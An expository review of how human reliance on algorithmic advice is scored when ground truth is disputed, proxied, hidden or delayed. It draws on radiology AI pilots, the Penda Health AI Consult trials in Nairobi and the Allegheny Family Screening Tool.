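# Judging reliance on algorithmic advice when the right answer is disputed, hidden or late

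## How reliance is scored when the right answer is known

People increasingly make consequential decisions with advice from an algorithm. A radiologist sees a model's reading of a scan, a judge sees a risk score before ruling on bail, a loan officer sees a predicted chance of default, and a child-protection worker who screens hotline calls sees a score for the family concerned. In each case, the algorithm supplies a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Reliance means following the recommendation.

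Algorithmic advisers and people both make mistakes, so neither accepting every recommendation nor ignoring all of them is likely to work well. Researchers therefore ask whether people rely on advice appropriately, which in laboratory studies usually means following advice that is right and rejecting advice that is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Other definitions exist, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations so rarely improve AI-advised decisions, notes that the literature has not defined appropriate reliance well.

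The laboratory definition needs a ground truth, meaning the answer that a researcher treats as correct when scoring a judgment or a recommendation. Ground truth is easy to find for a photograph of a bird or a jar of jellybeans, but it can be much harder to find in medicine, criminal justice, lending, hiring and child protection. Experts may dispute the answer, the records may hold only a stand-in for it, the decision itself may hide or change it, or it may take years to arrive. How each of these difficulties affects a reliance score depends on how researchers compute the score.

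### The two-step experiment

Most experiments follow a format that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is the person who receives advice and decides. The participant studies a case and gives a first answer, then sees the adviser's recommendation and gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used a procedure with two or more steps.

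When a participant agrees with the advice, researchers need the participant's first answer, given before seeing the advice, to tell whether the advice persuaded the participant or matched what they already thought. Older measures cannot distinguish the two because they compare only the advice with the final answer.

For example, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 lay participants in the United Kingdom to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants looked at a patient's symptoms, chose a disease, read a model's diagnosis and could then revise their choice. They did this 120 times, 60 times with each of two models. The researchers knew which disease each patient had because they generated the cases for each disease themselves, using the symptoms that medical websites list for it and making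 the more frequently listed symptoms more likely to appear.

The researchers also used the answer key to select the advice before the experiment began. They drew 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each model's output, so participants received advice that was wrong half the time. The two models were actually right on about 82% and 73% of test cases. Adding errors gives participants enough bad advice to reject and holds the adviser's visible accuracy constant across conditions. However, the experiment then measures how people respond to a mix of good and bad advice that neither model would give them in practice.

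### Four results and two ratios

In a yes-or-no task, when a person's first answer differs from the advice, exactly one of the two is right. The person then either switches to the advice or keeps their first answer. This gives four possible results, shown here with counts from an invented example of 40 disagreements.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
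| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance | 4 |

The calculation excludes cases in which the person and the adviser agree from the start, because they can't show whether the person relied on the adviser. Two ratios, introduced in 2023, summarise the remaining cases.

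Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

In the example, the advice is right in 24 of the 40 disagreements, and the person switches to it in 18 of those 24, so RAIR is 75%. In the other 16, the person's first answer is right, and the person keeps it in 12, so RSR is also 75%. Someone who chose correctly every time would score 100% on both.

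The person in the example finishes with 30 correct answers out of 40. Following every recommendation would have produced 24, and ignoring every recommendation 16. The person did better by telling good advice from bad, and the two ratios together show that ability. Someone who switched in 60% of disagreements, regardless of the case, would get a RAIR of about 60% and an RSR of about 40%. The two ratios add up to roughly 100% whenever someone switches indiscriminately in a yes-or-no task, but they add up to 150% in the example.

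Either ratio alone can mislead, because a general tendency to follow or reject the adviser raises one and lowers the other. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) notes that a user who strongly resists AI may avoid misleading advice but also miss useful corrections. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a similar pattern when participants saw advice from several AI models at once in tasks about income, recidivism and dating. With panels of three models, RAIR was higher when the models agreed, and RSR was higher when they disagreed. Disagreement made people more willing to keep their own answers, but with panels of five this did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate.

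A single overall score can mislead in the same way, because when advice is right more often than wrong, a general rise in compliance is enough to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and explanations did not affect adherence to correct and incorrect advice differently. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people to recognise errors.

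In the diagnosis experiment, von Felten and colleagues compared a model trained on equal numbers of cases for each disease with one trained mostly on dengue. With the balanced model, average RAIR was .55 and average RSR was .58. With the dengue-heavy model, RSR rose to .75 but RAIR fell to .12, meaning that when participants were wrong and the model was right, they accepted its advice only about one time in eight. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the model favoured dengue and stopped following its advice, even when it was sound.

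Some of the rejections scored as under-reliance may have been reasonable. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but the balanced set of patients spread cases evenly over the three diseases and the other set over-sampled dengue. A participant who believed the instructions had a sensible reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, yet the scoring counted this as under-reliance whenever dengue was the recorded answer. Because the task had three possible answers, a participant could also say cold and the adviser influenza when the correct answer was dengue, and neither ratio covers such a case.

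### What the ratios require of the answer key

Both ratios depend on sorting cases by who was right. An error in the answer key therefore moves a case from one ratio to the other and reverses its grade, even though the person's behaviour is the same. If the recorded answer was mistaken in three of the table's six cases of under-reliance, and the person was right, those three cases become correct self-reliance. RAIR then rises to 18 out of 21, or 86%, and RSR to 15 out of 19, or 79%. If the mistakes were instead in three of the 18 apparently correct switches, RAIR would drop to 71% and RSR to 63%.

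The ratios measure what they appear to measure only if there is an agreed answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. The same can be true of professional judgments, such as when two qualified specialists read the same scan differently.

The recorded answer must also measure the outcome that decision-makers care about, such as a patient's need for care or a child's safety. This target outcome may go unrecorded, and datasets usually contain a proxy, a recorded measure that stands in for it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of medical cost as a proxy for medical need and re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. If a physician rejects a recommendation because the patient is sicker than past spending suggests, the physician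 may be right about need but still be scored as wrong against cost.

Scoring reliance this way also requires that the decision neither hide the answer nor change it. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. A school that tutors a student whom a model expects to fail may cause the student to pass. The warning then looks like an error in the records, even though it may have been sound.

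Finally, the answer has to be available when the researcher scores reliance. It is available immediately for synthetic patients, but a researcher may have to wait ten years to learn whether a child stayed safe over that period.

All four requirements concern what the researcher knows, not whether participants ever learn the answer, though discussions of feedback and ground truth often confuse the two. Experimenters commonly hold a complete answer key and show participants none of it. Von Felten and colleagues, for example, describe no step that tells participants the true diagnosis after each patient, yet the researchers could score every answer. By contrast, one condition in Ben Green and Yiling Chen's experiment on lending and pretrial release, which Guerdan and colleagues discuss, gave participants immediate outcome feedback.

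Outside the laboratory, the person who receives advice may learn the right answer when the evaluator does not. A doctor may hear from a patient months later that a diagnosis was wrong, while the hospital's database never records the error. The doctor then knows something about the adviser that an evaluator using the database cannot see. Evaluators cannot score reliance without an answer key, but even in an experiment with flawless scores, participants who get no feedback may be unable to learn how good the advice is.

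### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Guerdan and colleagues offer a way to see which of these problems a given task has. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, with five elements:

- X, the recorded information that the algorithm uses, such as medical records or a lending history. The person usually sees it too.
- Z, information that only the person has, such as what a caller's voice conveyed on the phone.
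- D, the decision, which combines the human's judgment with the algorithm's prediction.
- Y\*, the target outcome, which nobody observes directly.
- Y, the proxy in the dataset, which the algorithm learns to predict.

Arrows run from X to both the human and the algorithmic part of the decision, and from Z to the human part only. A measurement link connects Y\* with Y, and the better the proxy, the less the two differ. The diagram does not specify which way causation runs between the information and the outcomes, because this varies by field. Age may contribute to a future illness, but an existing illness causes the test results the doctor reads.

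The most important arrow runs from the decision D to the outcomes Y and Y\*. A task with this arrow has a decision-dependent outcome. For example, releasing a defendant makes re-arrest possible, and treatment changes the course of a disease. Guessing how many jellybeans are in a jar doesn't change the number, so that task lacks the arrow and its outcome is decision-independent.

A poor proxy can distort the scoring in both kinds of task. The answer key for a jellybean count is about as good as possible, but three annotators' ratings don't establish that an online comment is objectively toxic, even though the ratings don't depend on any decision about the comment. Outcomes that do depend on a decision bring further problems. Records may show outcomes only for cases decided one way, which researchers call selective labels. The action taken may change the outcome, which is an intervention effect.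 The cases that received a particular decision may also differ systematically from those that did not. If they differ in information the algorithm never had, statistical correction becomes much harder, because the same hidden facts may have affected both the past decision and its result.

In a decision-independent task, private information, Z, mostly helps, because a person who knows something the algorithm does not can catch some of its mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of house-price prediction, where an experiment withheld three of eight facts about each house from the model but gave them to participants. In a decision-dependent task, private information may have influenced the past decisions used to build the answer key. If so, it distorts the evidence a researcher would use to judge the algorithm.

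In a laboratory task, the outcome can depend on decisions made before the experiment, when the data were produced, rather than on the participant's own decision. A participant who guesses whether a past defendant was re-arrested has no effect on that defendant, but judges had earlier decided whom to release, and re-arrest could appear in the records only for those people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore classify Green and Chen's lending and release tasks as decision-dependent. They do the same with a well-known experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-workers on people's loss of confidence in algorithms after seeing them err. Participants in that experiment forecast the success of business-school students, and a school has grades only for the students it admitted. Guerdan and colleagues treat guessing a person's income from census data, or an occupation from a written biography, as decision-independent.

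The classification helps readers judge how far an experiment's results generalize. A finding from a jellybean experiment may also apply to estimating forest cover from satellite images. Applying it to bail requires a further argument because a bail decision, unlike a guess about jellybeans, can affect the outcome.

### What experimenters have taken for granted

Guerdan and colleagues then used the diagram to examine the experimental literature. They started from an earlier survey of more than one hundred studies published between 2018 and 2021, added studies from 2022 and recent preprints, and kept those in which an algorithm made predictions to support a decision. Of the 72 studies that qualified, 66 (about 92%) varied something about the joint human-algorithm decision while assuming that the proxy was equivalent to the target outcome, that the person and the algorithm had the same information,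 and that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

Each of the six exceptions departed from the standard setup in one respect. Two gave participants information that the model lacked, one dealt with disagreement over what counts as toxic, and one examined selection in hiring. The other two looked at considerations that a risk prediction leaves out, such as the value of a defendant's liberty. No study in the review experimentally varied how a decision affected its outcome, and none examined several of these problems together.

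The 92% describes how researchers designed their studies and is not an error rate. All three assumptions are close to true for counting jellybeans, so an experiment on that task loses nothing by adopting them. Problems arise in tasks such as lending and pretrial release, where the assumptions are doubtful, and in moving from simple tasks to professional settings. Guerdan and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tried to separate warranted scepticism towards an adviser aimed at the wrong target from unwarranted distrust of an algorithm simply because it is one. This gap directly affects reliance scores, because RAIR cannot separate the two either. If the proxy is the answer key, a social worker who overrides the adviser for a good reason that the proxy misses can receive the same low score as a colleague who overrides it out of dislike for computers.

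That count ends with the literature of early 2023. It is harder to establish whether practice has changed since. Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review covers work up to the end of 2025 and does document a change in how researchers count reliance. Ten of its 22 studies reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, two measures that had only just appeared when Guerdan and colleagues were writing. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance as separate figures. Recording a first answer has become standard. In these respects, researchers have become more careful about measuring what people did.

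The evidence on the answer key is thinner and mostly indirect. Raees and Papangelis did not repeat the earlier count or code how each experiment established its correct answers. They do observe that researchers have mostly tried these measures on classification tasks with a fixed ground truth, where the participant can only accept or reject the advice. They add that the output of generative AI often has no fixed ground truth. The tasks in their corpus involve hotel reviews, bird photographs, mazes and logic puzzles, as well as loan approval and recidivism. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so very few participants would have had the professional knowledge to question an answer key.

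The review's inclusion criteria also limit its coverage. A study had to measure appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and computing over-reliance or under-reliance requires a correct answer for every case. The criteria would therefore probably have excluded an experiment that did without a single answer key or judged participants in some other way. The review is good evidence that researchers who score reliance against known answers still do so in much the same kind of task, but it cannot show how many others have begun to work without known answers.

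## When experts disagree about the right answer

In much professional work, the closest thing to an answer key is another professional's opinion. Developers of medical AI commonly ask physicians to label cases, then treat those labels as ground truth when they train a model and report its accuracy. A researcher scoring doctors' reliance on the model would probably use the same kind of labels. But physicians often disagree about the same case, and what an evaluator should do about this depends on why they disagree.

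### Why experts give different answers

Sometimes an expert has made a mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a visit to a Nairobi clinic in which staff missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach. If a developer had used the recorded diagnosis as a label, the label would have been wrong, but anyone who checked the laboratory result could have corrected it.

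In other cases nobody has made a mistake, but the evidence does not settle the question. A mammogram may show a patch that could be cancer or harmless tissue, and two careful radiologists may judge it differently. Looking at the image again won't help much, though a biopsy might.

Experts can also agree about what they see but disagree about what a category means. Managers at a US hospital who were testing a tool that sorts chest X-rays changed the label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". The X-rays were the same, but the change affected how many patients would move up the radiologists' queue. *Position*, a paper on how people construct ground truth (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), describes a catalogue of Martian craters that counted a crater as "fresh" only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it, so a recent crater with no earlier image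 would count as "not fresh". In another project, a model that sorted Martian terrain into 14 types was 74% accurate, and a model trained on the same pixels grouped into five broader types was 92% accurate. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for.

A real dispute may have several causes. Radiologists estimate a child's skeletal age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with the images in a medical atlas. Hospitals use different atlases, neighbouring images can be hard to tell apart, and the same radiologist may choose a different image on another day. An evaluator who has only two different ages cannot tell which of these caused the difference.

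### What a flawed answer key does to the scores

Suppose, for now, that every case does have a right yes-or-no answer, and that the reference (the expert label that serves as the answer key) is sometimes wrong. The adviser is right with probability *a* and the reference with probability *r*. If they err independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

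An adviser that is 95% accurate appears to be only 81.5% accurate when scored against a reference that is 85% accurate. Out of 2,000 cases, the two would agree on 1,630, including 15 in which both were wrong. The other 370 would be counted as the adviser's errors, but in 285 of them, more than three-quarters, the adviser would be right and the reference wrong.

An evaluator who knows *r* can correct for this using *a* = (agreement + *r* − 1) ÷ (2*r* − 1). But the correction works only if the adviser's errors are independent of the experts', and an adviser trained on labels from the same experts may have learned their mistakes. An adviser that copied the reference exactly would be right 85% of the time but score 100%, above the better adviser's 81.5%. If a second hospital tested the same adviser against experts who were also 85% accurate, but whose mistakes were independent of the first group's,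 it would score 74.5%.

Reliance scores can change just as much. In the earlier example of 40 disagreements, relabelling three of the six cases of under-reliance raised both ratios. If a second group of experts reviews all six and agrees with the person each time, RAIR rises from 75% to 100% (18 out of 18) and RSR from 75% to 82% (18 out of 22).

Revising the answer key also changes the lesson for managers. Under the original key, following every recommendation gave 24 correct answers and ignoring every one gave 16, so a manager might have encouraged staff to accept more advice. Under the revised key, the totals are 18 and 22, so the same manager would have reason to encourage more scepticism.

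### Five radiology tools in one hospital

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers at a large US hospital, called Urbanside in the paper, worked through this problem. Between January and November 2019 the researchers observed 31 meetings about AI tools, conducted 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI. Most of the 23 managers were practising radiologists who also helped decide which tools their sections should adopt.

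The managers first looked at each tool's published accuracy, usually the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then asked who had labelled the developers' data and how experienced those people were. Five tools looked good enough to test on Urbanside's own patients. For each test, the managers chose Urbanside radiologists to supply the reference answers and measured how closely the tool's output matched those answers.

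| Tool and task | Reported accuracy | Developers' answer key | Urbanside's answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline three tumour regions on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for the three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age: estimate skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 for matching experts within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
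| Mammogram: mark likely cancers | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound: classify a marked lesion | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after one year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up where available, mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Chest triage: find 14 conditions and flag urgent X-rays | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 conditions, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

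None of the five tools met the managers' expectations. The managers saw that the brain-tumour tool had outlined part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues report the results mainly through the managers' reactions, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy dropped.

The managers found several possible reasons for it. The bone-age tool had been tested only at the hospital that developed it, and its developers might have followed a different standard from the one Urbanside's radiologists had learned. The brain-tumour tool was developed from a limited set of research-grade images, while scans in daily practice were messier. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical history. The mammogram tool's developers had compared it with experts who saw only the current image. This made the comparison even but very unlike ordinary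 practice, in which radiologists also look at earlier mammograms and failing to do so counts as malpractice.

Then the managers examined their own answer key. The senior neuroradiologist's outline of one tumour had patchy areas at its core, and when the managers discussed it, they described very different ways of drawing the same borders. One manager thought the outline was acceptable under their standard protocol but that the protocol itself might be poor. The bone-age managers realised they did not know how consistently they and their colleagues judged the same X-ray.

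Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that people can state and record, such as a diagnosis, and it is what labels store. Know-how is the practical skill experts use to reach a diagnosis they can defend, for example by comparing old images, examining the patient, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. A radiologist who rejects a tool's reading because last year's mammogram shows the same harmless patch is using know-how, and an answer key made from single images could score that rejection as under-reliance.

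The know-how explanation is persuasive, but the pilots are weak evidence about the two breast tools. As the table shows, the developers had checked their tools against biopsies or one-year follow-up, while Urbanside relied mostly on one radiologist's judgment. One manager pointed out that finding missed cancers takes at least a year, and the pilot's follow-up lasted three months. Poor agreement could have come from the tool, the radiologist or both.

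There is also some doubt about how the mammogram tool's developers tested it. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) describe what appears to be the same tool and write that the answer key came from a panel of radiologists who looked at a single mammogram. The 2021 paper lists biopsy results instead. If the panel supplied the key, the tool's high score measured its agreement with experts working under artificial conditions. If biopsies did, the key was much better, and the problem was that the radiologists compared with the tool had to work without the earlier images they would normally use.

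Urbanside went ahead with three of the tools anyway, mostly for reasons other than measured accuracy. Radiologists would still read every X-ray that the chest tool sorted, so a false alarm would do little harm, and a faster reading could help an urgent patient. For bone age and brain tumours, the existing methods were so inconsistent that managers thought even a flawed tool might improve them. The breast tools offered no clear benefit to make up for their errors, and the ultrasound tool also slowed radiologists down because they had to draw two boxes around each lesion. According to the 2023 article, managers also decided to work with the hospital's data scientists on a new breast-cancer tool with better labels.

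These were image classifiers from 2019 or earlier, in one department, and their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The difficulty with labels has persisted, however. Högberg and colleagues summarise field research from 2023, which found that regulations, commercial demands and differences between experts influence how teams label data for medical AI. Research from 2025 found that developers trusted expert labels because a human had made them, though they recognised that the human could be wrong.

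### How often physicians disagreed about the same visit

The Nairobi study measures expert disagreement in a more recent setting, with a language model as the adviser. Penda Health runs a network of primary-care clinics in the city, staffed largely by clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship. From January to April 2025, Penda gave half of its clinicians a tool, AI Consult, that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red mark brings up a warning the clinician must acknowledge but can then overrule.

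Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians to rate the notes from 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits, without telling them about the tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. For 1,387 visits, two physicians gave independent ratings. All 108 physicians had received training by video call, a set of agreed examples for each score, and regular opportunities to ask questions.

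They still often disagreed about whether there had been an error. The study reports Fleiss' kappa, which compares observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.29 for errors in investigations, 0.26 for history, 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. The physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. A kappa of 0.22 therefore corresponds to agreement on just over 61% of visits.

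The agreement formula gives a rough estimate of how this would affect a score. If every visit had a right answer, and the physicians were equally accurate and erred independently, agreement of 61% would mean each was right about 74% of the time. An adviser with a true accuracy of 95% would appear about 71% accurate when scored against one of them. In the example of 40 disagreements, random errors at the physicians' error rate would, on average, turn a true RAIR of 75% into about 66% and a true RSR of 75% into about 58%. The person would look much more like someone who switches indiscriminately. These figures are only illustrative, because some of the physicians' disagreements were probably about what counts as an error, and in those cases raters have no "true accuracy" to estimate.

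Penda managers tracked reliance without outside physicians by calculating the share of each clinician's visits that were "left in red", meaning that the tool's final response in at least one category was still a red warning. Clinicians with the tool saw their own rate and how they ranked against colleagues, and peer champions coached them every week. Their rate fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for clinicians without the tool, for whom the software ran silently in the background.

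This measure assumes that the adviser is right. The physicians' ratings offer a partial check on that assumption. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning and 34% of those that ended in green, so the warnings were informative. For diagnosis the figures were 46% and 21%, so physicians saw no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with a red diagnosis warning. For investigations, physicians found errors in about 30% of visits whether they ended in red or green, so ignoring a red warning about tests was not associated with more errors.

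### What panels, models and spreads of ratings assume

Asking several experts is the obvious way to improve an answer key. If three raters are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. An adviser that is 95% accurate would then appear 89.5% accurate when scored against the majority, compared with 81.5% against a single rater. This gain depends on the raters' errors being independent. Three radiologists reading the same uninformative image may all make the same mistake, and three who trained with the same atlas will share its definition of bone age.

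How a panel combines its opinions also matters. If one radiologist puts a child's skeletal age at ten and another at twelve, the average is eleven, which neither of them gave. Discussion works well for correcting mistakes because it can bring out a fact that one rater missed. It is less useful when the evidence is too thin to settle the question, since the raters may agree only because one of them gave way.

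Language models are a cheaper source of extra ratings. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians. On errors in history-taking, the models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.31 compared with 0.26. The models' ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult, with treatment errors falling by 22% and 19%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model also checked the notes during the visit, so clinicians were in effect writing for a similar model. An adviser and a rater from the same company may also share mistakes, which would bring back the problem of the adviser that copies its reference.

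*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find bad items in BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences in which one is meant to be acceptable and the other not. A panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, while human judgments cast doubt on 5.5%. When asked to choose between the two sentences, the models nearly always picked the benchmark's intended answer. Because most intended answers were right, the models looked accurate even though they missed most of the errors.

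Latent-class models are statistical models that treat the true answer as a hidden variable. The best known, the Hui–Walter model, needs two yes-or-no tests, or two raters, applied to every patient in two groups where the condition is not equally common. In each group, the results can combine in four ways (both yes, both no, or one of each in either order). The four proportions add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, or six in all. This matches the number of unknowns: how common the condition is in each group, and each test's sensitivity (how often it detects the condition) and specificity (how often it correctly rules it out). The model can therefore estimate the accuracy of both tests without an answer key, provided that both do better than chance.

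The estimate depends on the strong assumptions that the tests err independently once the true answer is fixed and that each test is equally accurate in both groups. If an adviser and a radiologist both miss the same faint tumours, the model counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and overestimates how accurate both are. The model also assumes that a true answer exists. When two raters define "abnormal" differently, the software still produces estimates, but they describe a hidden category that may not be what either rater meant.

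When several answers are defensible, an evaluator can keep all the experts' ratings instead of reducing them to one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a related task, choosing language models to rate the output of other AI systems. Evaluators usually collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one "gold" label and prefer the model that matches those labels most often. A model chosen this way can perform as much as 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for items with no single correct rating.

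If nine of ten experts call one item harmful and six of ten call another harmful, majority voting labels both "harmful". A model that calls the second item harmless then loses as many points as one that calls the first harmless, even though four of the ten experts agree with it.

The same idea applies to reliance scores. Suppose experts split evenly on the six rejections in the example of 40 disagreements. An evaluator could report that RAIR lies between 75% and 100% and RSR between 75% and 82%, depending on whose answers serve as the key. Counting each disputed case as half right and half wrong gives 86% and 79%, the same as relabelling three of the six. This assumes that the experts consulted represent those whose opinions should count, and that their disagreements are reasonable. Plain mistakes in the experts' ratings would also affect the scores, so an evaluator still has to find and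 correct them first.

### Expert ratings and patient outcomes in Nairobi

When experts disagree, a further test can sometimes settle the question. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit at which a clinical officer using AI Consult heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credited the tool with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Follow-up of this kind gives a much better answer than another reading of the notes. But to serve as the answer key for a whole study, a test has to be accurate, measure the condition in question and be given to patients whether or not anyone suspected a problem. If only patients with suspicious scans have biopsies, cancers in the other patients go unrecorded.

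Penda followed up its patients by telephone, so Korom and colleagues could compare the physicians' ratings with how patients fared. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians lacked the tool. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and fewer than 40% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

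*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same network. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed nearly all of its patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

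Experts again rated the care more highly. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for both diagnosis and treatment plan. The gap between ratings and outcomes has at least two plausible explanations. The trial may have missed a benefit to patients, because treatment failure was rare and the trial was large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1% but not a modest improvement. Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. The other explanation is that some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping, since the physicians rated written notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones in the earlier study.

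The patient outcome also involved opinion. "Treatment failure" covered deaths, unplanned hospital care, missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. Two panel members judged each reported event separately and discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they could not agree. The trial therefore compared one kind of expert judgment with another based on more information.

The panel also judged reliance directly by reviewing 1,000 red warnings, 92% of which it considered at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision to follow or reject the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Since clinicians rejected the advice outright in 232 cases, at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following it fully or in part. RAIR and RSR don't account for partial acceptance,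 which seems to be how these clinicians usually responded.

Patients' behavior after a visit could also mislead evaluators. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients prescribed medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An evaluator who took fewer outside visits as a sign of better care would have scored the inappropriate prescriptions higher.

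## When the recorded outcome is not what the professional is trying to achieve

Penda's count of outside visits could be accurate and still be a poor measure of good care. A second expert can catch a mistaken diagnosis, but rechecking the visit records would not show whether the count reflects good care.

### Mismeasured goals and missing goals

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and co-workers examined the use of predicted costs in American health care as a proxy for how much care patients needed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) explains that the predictions helped to set priorities for programmes that coordinate care for people with complex conditions. Obermeyer's team compared spending on patients with similar needs and found that it was often considerably lower for Black patients than for white patients. An algorithm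 could therefore predict costs well and still rank a healthier white patient above a sicker Black one.

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $7,000, because the second has more trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that predicted both costs exactly would rank the first patient well above the second. If a nurse sensibly moved the second patient up the list, that would count as under-reliance when judged against the cost records.

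A better measure of illness would correct that mistake. The answer key is harder to correct when a decision has several goals and the proxy covers only one of them. A judge ruling on bail cares about whether the defendant will reoffend, but also about the defendant's liberty, job and family. The judge could not use even a perfect record of reoffending to decide how much those other concerns should count. Guerdan and colleagues call these concerns omitted payoffs. To account for them, an evaluator needs to measure more outcomes, and someone has to decide how to weigh them.

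### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Screening calls to a child-protection hotline involves both problems. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool covers reports that the county may either investigate or dismiss. It was still in use in May 2024, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

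A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records, rates the risk to the child and runs the tool, which uses county data to produce a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor can override it by giving written reasons.

The tool's first version, which the county used until November 2018, combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the current report. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Staff saw whichever score was higher, according to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. County leaders never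 liked the first model. People call the hotline again for many reasons, and a county review found that the chance of another report was a poor guide to whether a family needed investigating. By 2024 the county described the tool as estimating the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal from home within two years.

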